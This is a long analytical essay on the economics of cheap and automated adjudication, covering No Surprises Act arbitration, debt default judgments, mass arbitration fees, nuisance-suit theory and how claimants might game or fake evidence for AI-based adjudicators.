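Innovation for Justice's *A Continuum of UX Innovation in Utah* is less favorable. It reports that the platform had less participation and fewer resolutions than the state expected, and that the courts brought in the group's researchers to find out how to improve it. The two accounts are compatible, because an increase from 14% to 25% is large but still left three-quarters of respondents taking no part, even though they could do so from home. A better website does little for respondents who can't pay the debt or never saw the notice.

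### Why marketplaces are different

Online retailers handle disputes on a much larger scale. The National Center for State Courts, which gives eBay, Amazon and Walmart as examples, puts the number at more than 60 million a year, with 90% resolved without a mediator or judge. That 90% includes disputes that buyers and sellers settled between themselves as well as those that software decided.

A marketplace that handles the payment can withhold it from the seller or refund the buyer, so it doesn't need a court to enforce the result. It also already has contact details for both parties. Sellers who ignore a complaint can lose the dispute, their ratings and eventually their account.

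Suppose a buyer has an 80% chance of winning a $100 refund. If the marketplace pays winners automatically, the complaint is worth $80. If the buyer has to go to a tribunal and then has only an even chance of collecting, it is worth $40, which is less than a $75 filing fee, so the buyer doesn't file. A large share of marketplace disputes are probably like this and would never reach even a very cheap court.

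Marketplaces can also end a dispute without deciding who was right. A company may pay a $20 refund because the customer's future purchases are worth more, though easy refunds can tempt people to fake complaints. A court can't use its own money to satisfy a claimant. The 60 million figure therefore reflects how often people complain when complaining is easy and winners get paid, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many would file with an automated court.

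American courts have adopted some of the technology. Modria, one of the two platforms that most of the courts in The Markup's survey used, began at eBay and PayPal. It lets people negotiate online, but it doesn't give courts the power to take money from a respondent's account. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal also lacks that power, and users in its 2024/25 survey commonly complained that it doesn't enforce its own orders.

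## How do organisations that file in bulk use a cheap forum?

Bulk filers, the organisations that bring large numbers of similar claims, gain more from a cheap forum than people with a single grievance do, because they can spread their fixed costs over thousands of cases. If a firm spends $200,000 a year on software, templates and training, plus $20 on each claim, it spends $2,020 per claim when it files 100 a year but only $40 when it files 10,000. A $100 cut in the forum's fee hardly matters to a firm filing 100 claims, but it can make whole categories of claim worth filing for a firm that files 10,000.

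A bulk filer also sees hundreds of decisions, so it learns which arguments work and which adjudicators are generous. It can then file only the claims most likely to succeed.

### Arbitration over American medical bills

The No Surprises Act, a US law in force since 2022, protects patients from large unexpected bills when a doctor or hospital outside their insurer's network treats them, for instance in an emergency. The doctor or hospital (the provider) must seek any further payment from the insurer, and human arbitrators settle disputes the two can't resolve.

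The insurer first pays what it thinks is right. If the provider wants more, the two sides have 30 business days to negotiate, and after that either can go to arbitration. Each side proposes a price, and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. The loser pays the arbitrator's fee, which in 2026 is $425 to $800 for a single dispute, and each side also pays the government a smaller administrative fee.

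Hoadley and Watts, in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*, explain that these rules were supposed to encourage compromise, since a party that names an extreme price risks losing outright. The Congressional Budget Office expected awards to stay close to a benchmark, the median rate that insurers have agreed with in-network providers.

Officials forecast about 22,000 disputes a year. The annual figures below come from the *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026) by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency that helps run the scheme. The 2026 figure is from Hoadley and Watts.

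| Period | Disputes filed |
|---|---|
| 2022 (from mid-April) | 200,184 |
| 2023 | 679,317 |
| 2024 | 1,463,868 |
| 2025 | 2,559,375 |
| First half of 2026 | about 1,750,000 |

The 2025 total was about 116 times the forecast. A rule announced in December 2023 raised the administrative fee from $50 to $115 per party, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2023), but the number of disputes still more than doubled the following year. British workers reacted very differently to employment tribunal fees, but those fees were large compared with many of their claims. An extra $65 is small compared with what a medical provider can expect to win.

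Even so, arbitration is unusual. Hoadley and Watts cite an industry survey in which providers accepted the insurer's first payment for 76% of the bills the law covers, negotiation settled another 18%, and 6% went to arbitration. If those figures are right, the two sides settle three-quarters of the bills that providers contest. So if the pool of possible disputes is large enough, a forum can be overwhelmed even when most disagreements settle.

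### A few filers who usually win

Providers started almost all of the 1.19 million disputes filed in the first half of 2025, and insurers started only 131, according to Becker's *Providers won 88% of No Surprises IDR determinations in early 2025*.

Three organisations accounted for 77% of the individual bills that arbitrators resolved in 2025. Two of them, Radiology Partners and TeamHealth, are large medical groups backed by private equity, and the third, HaloMD, files disputes for other providers. CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* shows less concentration, with the ten largest filers accounting for 66% of disputes in the second half of 2025. It counts disputes, and one dispute can contain many bills, so a filer that combines its bills looks smaller. Hoadley and Watts also found that many small local practices don't seem to use arbitration,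 though they may be just as unhappy with what insurers pay.

Providers won about 85% of decisions in 2025, and four of the five largest filers won more than 90%. The median winning provider received 4.45 times the benchmark, while the median award when insurers won was 1.05 times.

Those multiples may have causes other than biased arbitrators. Providers say that insurers' calculations make the benchmark artificially low, sometimes below what the public Medicare programme pays. For cheap services, even a small difference in dollars can produce a large multiple. Arbitrators also see only the bills that providers thought worth disputing, which may raise the providers' win rate.

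Insurers' failure to take part explains little of providers' high win rate. In the second half of 2025, 17% of decisions were made by default because one side hadn't submitted an offer or paid its fees. Providers won 90% of those decisions and 84% of the rest.

This example shows why large filers dominate. Suppose the benchmark for a treatment is $200 and the dispute follows the typical pattern for 2025. The insurer first pays $180 and then offers $210 in arbitration, while the provider asks for $890 and has an 85% chance of winning. The provider's expected award is $788, which is $608 more than the insurer has already paid. The provider must pay the $115 administrative fee, and it has a 15% chance of owing the arbitrator, say, $600, for an expected cost of $90.

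The remaining cost is preparing and submitting the documents, which the government estimated at $857 per dispute for the two sides combined. If the provider bears half of that, about $430, it would lose about $27 by filing. A bulk filer that has cut its paperwork to $50 a dispute would gain about $353 from the same bill.

Combining bills reduces the cost further. An arbitrator may charge up to $1,125 for a batch of 25, or $45 per bill. Other providers rely on large awards rather than many disputes. Between 2023 and 2025, surgery accounted for about 5% of disputed bills but $3.8 billion in awards, while radiology accounted for about 23% of disputed bills and $1.03 billion in awards.

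### Why predictable awards have not brought more settlements

If both sides can foresee that the provider will probably win, then according to bargaining theory they should settle for an amount that reflects those odds. In the example, the bulk filer would accept any total payment above $533. The insurer expects to pay the $788 award, $510 towards the arbitrator's fee, $115 to the government and perhaps $430 in paperwork, or $1,843 altogether. The settlement range therefore runs from $533 to $1,843.

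One explanation is that the insurer has to consider all its bills, including those that never reach arbitration. Suppose it receives 100 bills like this one and can't tell in advance which providers will file. If it pays $180 on each and six go to arbitration, those six cost it about $10,000 on top of the first payments. Paying $533 on every bill to avoid arbitration would cost an extra $35,300. Low first payments remain cheaper until about 21 of the 100 providers file. An insurer could therefore sensibly go on losing 85% of its arbitrations, though this calculation ignores bills that the parties negotiate.

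This resembles Bebchuk's model, with the insurer as the uninformed party, but the model doesn't explain why insurers don't settle later with large filers, whom they can easily recognise. Insurers may fear that paying those filers more would encourage other providers to hire a firm like HaloMD. Negotiating over thousands of small bills is also expensive. Each side accuses the other of not really trying to negotiate, according to the American College of Radiology's summary of the government's 2026 reforms (ACR, 2026). Providers complain that insurers rarely respond, while insurers complain that they receive many requests about bills the scheme doesn't cover.

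Congress tried to make past awards guide settlements. After a decision, the filer must wait 90 days before starting another dispute with the same insurer over the same or a similar service, and the parties are supposed to use the award as a reference price in the meantime. CMS could not tell whether this had prevented any disputes. Filers brought about 11% of disputes after a waiting period ended, so in those cases a recent award had not produced an agreement.

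Awards that predictably favour providers also encourage them to ask for more. Raising the $890 demand by $10 adds $8.50 to the expected award. A provider that loses receives $680 less and pays the $600 arbitrator's fee, so the higher demand is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of winning by more than about two-thirds of a percentage point. The largest awards grew accordingly, with one winning provider in ten receiving at least 12 times the benchmark in 2024 and nearly 18 times in 2025. Making arbitrators choose between the two sides' prices restrains extreme demands only if arbitrators reject those demands often enough.

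Providers also get the first say in which arbitration company hears a dispute, which could matter because outcomes vary widely between companies. In the last quarter of 2025, Island Peer Review Organization found for providers in 99.4% of disputes, with a median award of six times the benchmark. Medical Evaluators of Texas found for them in 54.5%, with a median award of 1.6 times the benchmark. The companies with the highest provider win rates and awards received the most cases.

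Arbitration companies earn a fee for each eligible dispute, so Hoadley and Watts suspect that some attract business by making generous awards. Differences in awards may also reflect the kinds of dispute each company receives, and some companies say that their awards are high because insurers send incomplete submissions. A single automated adjudicator would stop filers from shopping among arbitrators, but an operator paid per case would still profit from decisions that encouraged filing. Large filers would also be the first to learn how the adjudicator tends to decide.

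Hoadley and Watts put the cost at $16.6 billion for 2025, counting awards above the benchmark, fees and paperwork. *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations* (Atta, 2026) reports a lower estimate from the Employee Benefit Research Institute, which measured only the extra payments that employers' health plans owed. Associations of anaesthetists, radiologists and emergency doctors reject the higher figure as flawed, according to *Specialty providers refute hefty Georgetown estimates of No Surprises costs* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

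### Claims that should not have been there

The scheme doesn't cover medical bills that are governed by state law or still in the 90-day waiting period. In the second half of 2025, insurers challenged the eligibility of 42% of disputes, and arbitrators found 19% ineligible, down from 69% in early 2022. That 19% was still more than 250,000 disputes in six months.

A bulk filer may find it cheaper to submit doubtful bills than to check whether they are eligible. If checking costs $20 a bill and one bill in five is ineligible, the filer spends $100 for each ineligible bill it catches. It will skip the check if submitting an ineligible bill costs it less than $100, even if the insurer and the arbitrator then waste several hundred dollars on that bill. Arbitrators reportedly spend 50% to 80% of their time checking eligibility, and they earn nothing from a dispute they reject.

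Insurers have sued some high-volume filers and intermediaries, according to Georgetown CHIR's *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*. Lawsuits accusing HaloMD of exploiting the system had not succeeded by August 2026. Automated checks on the government's website now catch duplicates and some ineligible disputes before they reach an arbitrator. Software may be more useful for this screening than for choosing the award, since picking one of two prices is already the quicker part of the arbitrator's job.

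### A lower fee as the official response

The government's main response made arbitration cheaper. In May 2026 it cut the administrative fee from $115 to $15 per party, according to CMS's *Federal Rule Takes Aim at Health Care Bureaucracy* (2026). By law the fee may only cover the cost of running the scheme, so it falls as more people file and becomes a weaker deterrent.

Officials expect the cut to increase the number of fee payments by 30%. In the example above, it would raise the bulk filer's gain from $353 to $453 and turn the one-off filer's loss of $27 into a gain of $73. The lower fee could therefore attract small practices as well as more claims from large ones. It applied only to disputes started on or after 11 June 2026, according to CMS's *Federal IDR Operations Implementation Timeline*, so it can't explain most of the growth in the first half of that year.

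*Five Problems With No Surprises Act Arbitration and How to Fix Them* (Duffy and White, 2026) reports that officials are relying on other changes to reduce ineligible disputes by half or more. Insurers will have to use standard codes that show whether the law covers a bill, and providers will have to open negotiations through a government website, a feature that isn't due until 2027. The rule also limits a batch to 50 bills and shortens the waiting period after a batched decision to 30 business days, which should let large filers return sooner.

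Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat in Congress, wrote to six arbitration companies in September 2026 to ask how they choose awards and how they are paid (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Top Democrat investigates No Surprises arbiters*). The following month, insurers' and employers' groups asked the government to stop approving arbitrators until it had stricter standards (Hughes, 2026, *Insurers, employers urge CMS to pause No Surprises arbiter recertifications*).

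Duffy and White suggest that Congress could allow higher or tiered fees. Hoadley and Watts would consider replacing arbitration with a fixed payment standard. That would be the most predictable system, and nobody would need to file to learn the price, but the two sides would then argue over the formula for setting it.

### Debt claims that nobody answers

Bargaining matters much less in debt collection, because most people who are sued never reply. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, only 6% of people sued over debts respond, according to research cited in Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. Many claimants are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid accounts from banks and other lenders.

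A debt buyer can decide whether to sue by comparing the average cost of a case with the amount it expects to collect. Suppose it gets a default decision in 80% of its cases and collects 30% of what the court awards, so it expects to collect 24 cents per dollar of debt. Preparing and filing a case costs $150. If the respondent answers, the company spends another $500 on a lawyer, which adds an average of $30 per case if 6% of respondents answer. The average case therefore costs $180, so the company will sue over any debt above $750.

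Speed changes that threshold even if neither side makes an offer. If the court takes a year to decide, some debtors will have moved or lost their jobs, and the company may value the money a fifth less. It will then sue only over debts above about $940. If the court decided within a few days, every debt between $750 and $940 would also be worth suing over.

If more respondents answered, say 30%, the average cost would rise to $300 and the threshold to $1,250, even if the company won just as often. Online systems that make it easier to reply, like those in Ohio and Utah, could therefore discourage some lawsuits as well as change how others end. Software that only speeds up default decisions increases the bulk filer's return without helping respondents who don't reply.

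### Checking default judgments in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues tested whether AI could make review both faster and more careful. Staff at the Los Angeles court review up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year. Staff lawyers spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages.

The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer. In 4% of them, the claimant should have got nothing because of a serious defect, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount requested because it didn't match the original claim. In 32%, there were errors that the claimant should have corrected before the court granted judgment. If the 4% rate holds across 30,000 requests a year, the court wrongly grants about 1,200 of these judgments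 annually.

They then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. For each requirement, it recommends whether the claim passes and quotes the supporting passages from the file so that a person can check the recommendation. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to 10 minutes per case to judge 12 cases on seven requirements, including whether the company had proved that it owned the debt.

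Students with the assistant got about 94% of the requirements right, compared with 88% without it, and took about 37 seconds on each instead of 49. They caught 17 of 18 mismatched amounts, while the unaided group caught 11. They caught nine of the 11 most serious defects, only one more than the unaided group, but they also wrongly rejected fewer sound claims on these serious grounds. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though some students were misled.

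This is good evidence that AI can help beginners with a well-defined checking task, but weaker evidence that it would help experienced staff. Even with help, the students needed more than four minutes a case. The unaided students were also much stricter than the court, which had rejected none of the 92 requests in one random sample, although six had serious defects. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court itself.

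The effect on filing would depend on how the court used the saved time. If it approved requests sooner, debt buyers would have more reason to sue. If it rejected more defective requests, debt buyers would have to keep better records or sue less often. Collection cases in Los Angeles have been rising since 2022, and Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers' use of AI could increase them further. The seven requirements do not cover whether the respondent received the papers.

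### The Dutch e-Court

e-Court, a private Dutch company, came closer to full automation. It offered online arbitration for unpaid bills, and its main users were large creditors such as health insurers, which named e-Court in their standard terms. The creditor submitted its claim as structured data, and software did most of the work of producing a decision, though a human arbitrator was formally responsible for it. Dutch law gave consumers a month to insist on an ordinary court instead.

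A creditor still needed a state court's permission to enforce an e-Court award. In early 2018, journalists and debt advisers questioned the company's independence and openness, and argued that many debtors didn't understand that they could choose a judge. The courts then stopped giving permission while they sought guidance from the Dutch Supreme Court on how closely to check such awards. Without enforcement, creditors had no reason to pay for the decisions, and e-Court stopped taking cases.

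Giving people a month to choose resembled the consent that protects parties in other arbitration, but these people often don't open letters about their debts. The claims could evidently be decided cheaply, but the company depended on judges being willing to enforce large numbers of decisions they hadn't examined. A similar service elsewhere would face the same problem.

### Charging claims firms at the UK Financial Ombudsman

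The UK Financial Ombudsman Service decides complaints against banks, lenders and insurers, and consumers pay nothing to use it. Claims firms, which bring complaints in return for a share of any compensation, used to pay nothing either. Since April 2025 they and other paid representatives have paid £250 per complaint after their first ten each year, and they get £175 back if the consumer wins.

The charge means a complaint needs a much better chance of winning to be worth bringing. Suppose a firm takes 30% of a £1,000 payout and spends £20 preparing the complaint. When filing was free, the firm broke even with a 7% chance of winning. With the charge, it makes £205 if it wins and loses £270 if it doesn't, so it needs a chance of about 57% to break even.

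A £300 complaint is no longer worth the firm's time, even if it is certain to win, because the firm's £90 share doesn't cover the £75 charge and £20 of work. A flat charge on bulk filers therefore removes small, strong claims as well as weak ones, as the employment tribunal fees did, but consumers who are able to file on their own can still do so for free.

Paid representatives brought far fewer complaints after the charge began in April. The charge probably caused much of the fall, though some of it may reflect firms filing early to avoid paying. Car finance, one of the largest sources of complaints, was also unsettled. The financial regulator had paused the deadlines for lenders to answer many of those complaints, and in August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled on when lenders owed compensation.

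The ombudsman also charges the businesses that consumers complain about, usually even when the businesses win. This puts pressure on them in a way better known from mass arbitration in the United States. Also charging the firm that files a complaint makes that firm bear some of the cost when the complaint fails. The No Surprises Act's arbitrator fee does the same, but a filer that wins 85% of the time rarely pays it.

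## Would cheap decisions encourage weak claims, or deter them?

Cheap decisions would deter claims that make money only because they are expensive to fight, but would encourage claims with a small but real chance of winning. Which effect is larger depends on what it costs to file and answer a claim, and on how often the adjudicator makes mistakes.

### Paying a claimant to go away

A worthless claim can win a settlement even if the respondent knows it is worthless. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, give the example of a claimant with a 1% chance of winning $1,000. Filing costs $25 and a trial would cost another $100, so the claimant would never go to trial for an expected award of $10. But the respondent would lose $1,000 by default if they ignored the claim, and defending it costs $200, so they will pay any demand up to $200.

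Suppose a client demands $10,000 from a builder over a leak that doesn't exist, and filing costs $25. If the builder must spend $5,000 to defend the claim, the client can get a settlement of up to $5,000. If a defence costs $50, the client can get at most $50. If the two split the avoided defence cost equally, the settlement falls from $2,500 to $25, which only covers the client's filing cost.

Filing could get cheaper too. If it cost $2, the client could still make up to $48, and a bulk filer with 10,000 such claims could make up to $480,000. A worthless claim is profitable whenever filing it costs less than the respondent will pay to get rid of it. AI drafting favours these claims in American courts because it has made filing cheaper while many respondents still pay lawyers to answer. Some of the extra settlements that Shah and Levy counted may be such payments, but court records don't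 show why a respondent paid.

Companies that face many similar claims can spread the cost of defense across them. In one of Rosenberg and Shavell's examples, a company facing 1,000 worthless claims spends $20,000 on evidence relevant to all of them and another $50 on each claim, or $70 per claim. The company can also refuse to pay the first few claimants to discourage the rest. A small builder who faces one such claim in ten years can do neither.

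Rosenberg and Shavell's argument relies on courts granting unanswered claims without much inquiry. Software that checked the evidence before issuing a default decision would reject some worthless claims even if the respondent did nothing. It would be less likely to reject a claim supported by plausible but invented evidence.

### When the respondent can't tell which claims are weak

A respondent may also pay because it cannot tell a weak claim from a strong one. Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, models a respondent who makes a single offer without knowing whether the claimant would drop the case if refused a settlement. Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, attribute a similar argument to Katz (1990), *The effect of frivolous lawsuits on the settlement of litigation*.

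Suppose 20% of claimants would drop their claims if they got no offer. The others would go to a decision, which would be worth anything from zero to $10,000 to them after their own costs, with every value equally likely. Let a be the share who would drop out, K the top of that range and C the two sides' combined decision costs. Bebchuk's condition for the best offer then becomes:

Offer = C − aK/(1 − a)

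With C at $5,000, the respondent offers $2,500. Claimants with worthless claims accept it, and so do the quarter of serious claimants whose cases are worth less than $2,500. Without weak claims, the respondent would offer $5,000 and half of the serious claimants would settle. Weak claims therefore halve the offer to serious claimants, and more of those claimants go to a decision.

Once C falls to $2,500, the respondent offers nothing, so weak claimants drop out and every serious claimant goes to a decision. A very cheap forum would therefore remove this reward for weak claims, but it would have to decide almost all the others. If C were $50, the respondent would make no offer even if only about one claim in 200 were weak.

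Bebchuk adds that rules forcing parties to disclose evidence make bluffing harder. A forum that required both sides to upload their documents before negotiating would have the same effect.

### When the costs come in stages

Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, showed that a claimant may be able to credibly threaten to bring a case that costs more than it is worth if the costs come in stages. In his example, as described by Schwartz and Wickelgren, the expected award is $100 and each side would spend $140 to reach a decision.

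If each side had to spend its $140 at once, the claimant would not proceed, because the expected award is only $100. But suppose each side spends $70 now and $70 later. After the first stage, the claimant would spend another $70 for an expected $100, so the threat to continue is believable. The claimant will then accept $30 or more, and the respondent will pay up to $170. If each side is equally likely to name the final price, the average settlement is $100. The claimant would spend the first $70 to get that, so the threat is believable from the start, and the respondent may as well settle immediately.

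Schwartz and Wickelgren object that the respondent can answer every demand with an offer of $30. The claimant can't do better by continuing, so the respondent has no reason to offer more. A claimant wouldn't spend $70 to collect $30, so the threat fails. They argue that respondents can use staged costs more effectively than claimants can, by threatening an expensive defence. In their example, a claimant gives up a $200 claim because the respondent could raise a defence that would make each side spend $140 and reduce the expected award to $100.

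Their objection is persuasive when replying to a demand costs nothing, but a respondent paying a lawyer by the hour may not want to keep bargaining. Under either theory, the tactic matters only when a decision is expensive. If a decision cost each side $2, the $100 claim would be worth pursuing without the tactic. Staged costs also can't help a claim that has no chance of winning, because the claimant would never pay for the last stage.

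Flat payments can have a similar effect. Rasmusen (1996), in *Nuisance Suits*, points out that a claimant who already pays a lawyer a salary may spend almost nothing extra on one more case. A monthly subscription to drafting software works the same way, making the claimant's threat to continue a case more believable.

### Small valid claims and long shots

The table applies Rosenberg and Shavell's model to four claims. It shows the most a claimant could get in a settlement if each side would have to spend either $5,000 or $50, with the respondent spending first.

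| Claim | Expected award | Highest settlement at $5,000 a side | Highest settlement at $50 a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of winning $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $50 |
| 2% chance of winning $10,000 | $200 | $5,000 | $250 |
| 70% chance of winning $300 | $210 | $300 | $260 |
| 60% chance of winning $10,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $6,050 |

A worthless claim can bring half as much as a strong one when decisions are expensive, but it brings less than 1% as much when they are cheap. Settlements are then close to what the claims deserve.

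The third row overstates how well small claimants usually do when decisions are expensive. Bebchuk notes that respondents often need to spend very little before the claimant has to spend something. Suppose a respondent can answer the $300 claim with a $20 letter, after which the claimant would have to spend $5,000. The claimant will give up, so the respondent won't pay more than $20. If continuing cost only $50, the claimant would continue and could get up to $260. Cheap decisions therefore help people whose valid claims are now too small to be a believable threat.

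Cheap decisions also help people with weak claims. If costs are $5,000, a claimant needs at least a 50% chance of winning to justify taking a $10,000 claim to a decision. If costs are $50, a 0.5% chance is enough. Someone who brought 1,000 of these claims at $50 each, with a 2% chance of winning each one, would spend $50,000 and win about $200,000.

Rasmusen would not call these nuisance claims, because they are worth pursuing to the end. He gives an example of a claim that sounds absurd but has a real chance, in which a man sued a telephone company because he couldn't get out of its phone booth before a drunk driver hit it. California's Supreme Court ruled that the man was entitled to a jury trial.

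Mistakes by the adjudicator can also make worthless claims worth bringing, so an adjudicator needs to be more accurate as it gets cheaper. Suppose it wrongly upholds one in 1,000 worthless claims for $10,000. The expected award is then $10 per claim, so bringing one would be unprofitable if it cost $50 but profitable if it cost $5.

### How a fee became a threat

In mass arbitration, lawyers file hundreds or thousands of near-identical individual demands against one company. The company has to pay most of the forum's fees, and those fees themselves put pressure on it.

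The practice grew out of contracts that require customers to arbitrate individually and give up the right to a class action, in which one case can resolve many people's claims. Companies could expect few individuals to pursue small claims alone. *Wallrich v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, a Harvard Law Review comment, quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Filing thousands of demands together made such claims worth a law firm's time and made the company's promise to pay for arbitration expensive to keep.

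The comment describes how 50,000 people filed arbitration demands against Samsung in September 2022, accusing it of collecting biometric data from their photographs in violation of Illinois law. Under the American Arbitration Association's fee schedule at the time, Samsung owed $300 for each of the first 500 cases, $225 for each of the next 1,000, $150 for each of the next 1,500 and $75 for each of the other 47,000. It owed $4,125,000 in total before any arbitrator had looked at a claim.

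Samsung alleged that some of the claims were duplicates and that others were in the names of dead or fictitious people, according to Class Defense Blog's *Seventh Circuit Reverses Order Forcing Samsung to Pay Arbitration Fees* (2024). The Seventh Circuit's opinion in *Paula Wallrich v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (2024) records that the Association agreed the filings were deficient, accepted corrected versions and then asked Samsung to pay.

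Samsung refused to pay its share of the fees, except for 14 Californians, whose state imposes heavy penalties for not paying. The other claimants could have paid Samsung's share themselves and gotten it back if they won, but they declined, so the Association closed their cases. A district court ordered Samsung to pay. In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit reversed that order, partly because the contract left fee disputes to the Association. It also found that a list of names and addresses didn't prove anyone on it was a Samsung customer.

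No arbitrator decided whether Samsung had broken the law. The claimants refused to advance about $82 each, which suggests that they or their lawyers didn't think the claims were worth that much once Samsung stopped responding to the pressure. But they may have lacked the money, or expected to win the fee dispute in court.

### New fees, batches and test cases

The American Arbitration Association changed its fees in January 2024. The table shows what a company would owe on 5,000 demands under the Association's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026), assuming that arbitrators are appointed directly and that each spends five hours on a case at the standard $300 an hour.

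| Stage | Added cost to the company | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | $8,125 | $8,125 |
| Individual cases go ahead | $866,875 | $875,000 |
| Arbitrators appointed | $2,250,000 | $3,125,000 |
| Hearings or final submissions scheduled | $3,000,000 | $6,125,000 |
| Arbitrators' time | $7,500,000 | $13,625,000 |

The total excludes the cost of the company's lawyers and the process arbitrator, who rules on preliminary questions such as whether the claimants met the filing requirements. The claimants would owe $3,125 at first and about $650,000 by the time arbitrators were appointed.

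The new rules mainly delay the financial pressure on companies, which gives the process arbitrator time to remove defective claims before the large fees are due. Samsung would have owed $750,000 at the start under the schedule that applied to it, so the Harvard comment has good reason to say that the new rules drastically reduce companies' fees. But Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor calculates that the rules save a company only about $700 on a case with a one-day hearing.

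Settlements now tend to come just before those bills. The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* reports that 72% of the 6,360 consumer cases that reached the individual stage and closed in 2025 ended in settlement. Of those settlements, 96% came before an arbitrator was appointed. Fewer than 1% of the closed cases ended in an award, compared with about 14% of ordinary consumer arbitrations. The Association suggests that companies may be settling to avoid paying arbitrators, and that preliminary rulings and early test awards may also help the parties agree.

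National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025), by a law firm that defends companies, describes mass arbitration as a way to extract payment for meritless claims. American Arbitration Association's *2024 Mass Arbitration Infographic* (2025) lists 73 awards among 7,123 closed consumer cases, but the rarity of awards doesn't prove that the claims were meritless, because strong claims settle too. The infographic's total of $364,699 and average of $10,131 imply that about 36 of the 73 claimants received money. The cases that ended in awards are too few and unusual to represent the rest, but they suggest that not all the claims were meritless.

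Companies and arbitration providers have also reduced the number of separate decisions. The law firm's review describes how one firm filed more than 100,000 claims with the provider JAMS, which could have cost over $12 million in fees. JAMS combined them into one arbitration, and a federal appeals court let that stand in 2025. Other contracts use test cases, known as bellwethers, while the remaining claimants wait. Testing 50 of the 5,000 claims in the table would cost the company about $144,000 in fees. Some judges have accepted bellwether clauses, but others have objected when claimants had no remedy for unreasonable delay.

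Refusing to pay arbitration fees has become easier too. In 2025 another federal appeals court overturned an order requiring X Corp., formerly Twitter, to pay more than $10 million in fees. California remains stricter, although Law360's *Courts Weigh Arb. Fee Fights 1 Year After Top Calif. Ruling* reports that an accidentally late payment no longer sends an employee's claim back to court.

### What would be left if a decision cost $5?

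If software decided the 5,000 demands at $5 each, the company would owe $25,000 in fees instead of $13.6 million. The fees would no longer pressure it to settle.

Suppose each of 5,000 claimants has a 10% chance of winning $1,000. Under the current schedule, fighting a claim to the end costs the company $2,725, so it would do better to pay every claimant in full, for a total of $5 million. If a decision cost $5 and the company's own work cost $20 per claim, it would pay no more than $125 each, or $625,000 in total. Honest claimants would also lose the extra money, but the company would still have to pay what their claims were worth.

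The $30 claims that companies once expected nobody to bring would also become worth filing. A company that adopted an automated arbitrator to escape mass arbitration fees might therefore have to pay more awards. Oliver Roberts, a co-founder of a legal AI company, predicts in the Bloomberg Government opinion piece *AI-Fueled Alternative Dispute Resolution Is Law's Next Frontier* (2024) that large companies will probably be the first to adopt such systems because they have strong financial incentives. He adds that companies already commonly require arbitration in their consumer contracts. Companies would presumably adopt automated arbitration where they expected to save more in fees than they lost in awards.

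A single adjudicator also makes similar claims more likely to win or lose together. If 5,000 human arbitrators each had a 10% chance of finding for the claimant, about 500 claimants would win. If one program decided the same legal question for everyone, there might be a 10% chance that all 5,000 would win and a 90% chance that none would. The average cost is the same, but a company that feared a sudden $5 million loss would pay more to avoid it. Claimants could also have one person file first, for $5, and file the other 4,999 demands only if that person won.

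### Learning what the software rewards

Once people know how an adjudicator decides, they can change what they show it, and a rule that used to sort them correctly may stop doing so. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification.

Suppose software grants a $100 refund to any claim whose evidence scores at least 50 out of 100, and that 50 is the right cut-off if nobody tries to influence the score. Claimants then discover they can add a point for every $5 they spend on staging photographs or rewriting their story. They can add up to 20 points before spending more than the refund is worth, so claims with a true score as low as 30 can now win.

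The operator can raise the cut-off to 70 so that the right claims win again, but a claimant with a true score of 60 then has to spend $50 to get a $100 refund they already deserved. An honest claimant with that score who submits the evidence as it is gets nothing. If AI lowers the price to $1 a point, it is worth adding up to 100 points to get the refund, and no cut-off can separate good claims from bad ones.

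Some responses to a known rule are useful. A builder who learns that signed approvals decide cases may start getting approvals signed, which prevents disputes. The operator should therefore prefer evidence that is easy to create honestly and hard to create afterwards, such as a bank record or a message that the other side also holds.

Claimants can also refile after losing. Suppose the software wrongly upholds a worthless $500 claim 5% of the time, and each attempt costs $5. If nothing stops the claimant from refiling, winning takes an average of 20 attempts and costs an average of $100. Software that always gives the same answer to the same text would reject an exact copy of a losing claim, but it might accept a reworded one. Letting people run the adjudicator privately before they file would make this easier, because they could test 20 versions for free and submit only the best.

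Splitting a claim can bring it under a different procedure. Under the Association's 2025 consumer rules, an arbitrator decides claims below $25,000 on documents alone unless a party asks for a hearing and the arbitrator thinks one is necessary. A claimant who would make a poor witness might prefer two claims for $20,000 each to one for $40,000. But the same rules let the Association treat several claims by one person under one contract as a single case.

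Respondents can adapt too, and a large company has more decisions to learn from. Roberts also warns that anyone with access to the system's code or data could alter its decisions, which would be more valuable than gaming them from outside.

### Faked evidence

Online retailers' refund departments are probably the closest equivalent to a forum that decides small claims almost for free, and a photograph may be the only evidence they see. In 2025, sellers on Chinese shopping sites complained that buyers were sending them AI-generated pictures of damaged goods. The complaints are evidence that buyers try this, but not of how often it succeeds.

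In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers say that recent suits against mortgage companies by self-represented litigants contained invented citations and arguments that courts had already rejected. Many of these litigants may have trusted the AI software and believed what they filed. The companies still have to spend money answering the claims, so even a weak claim has some settlement value.

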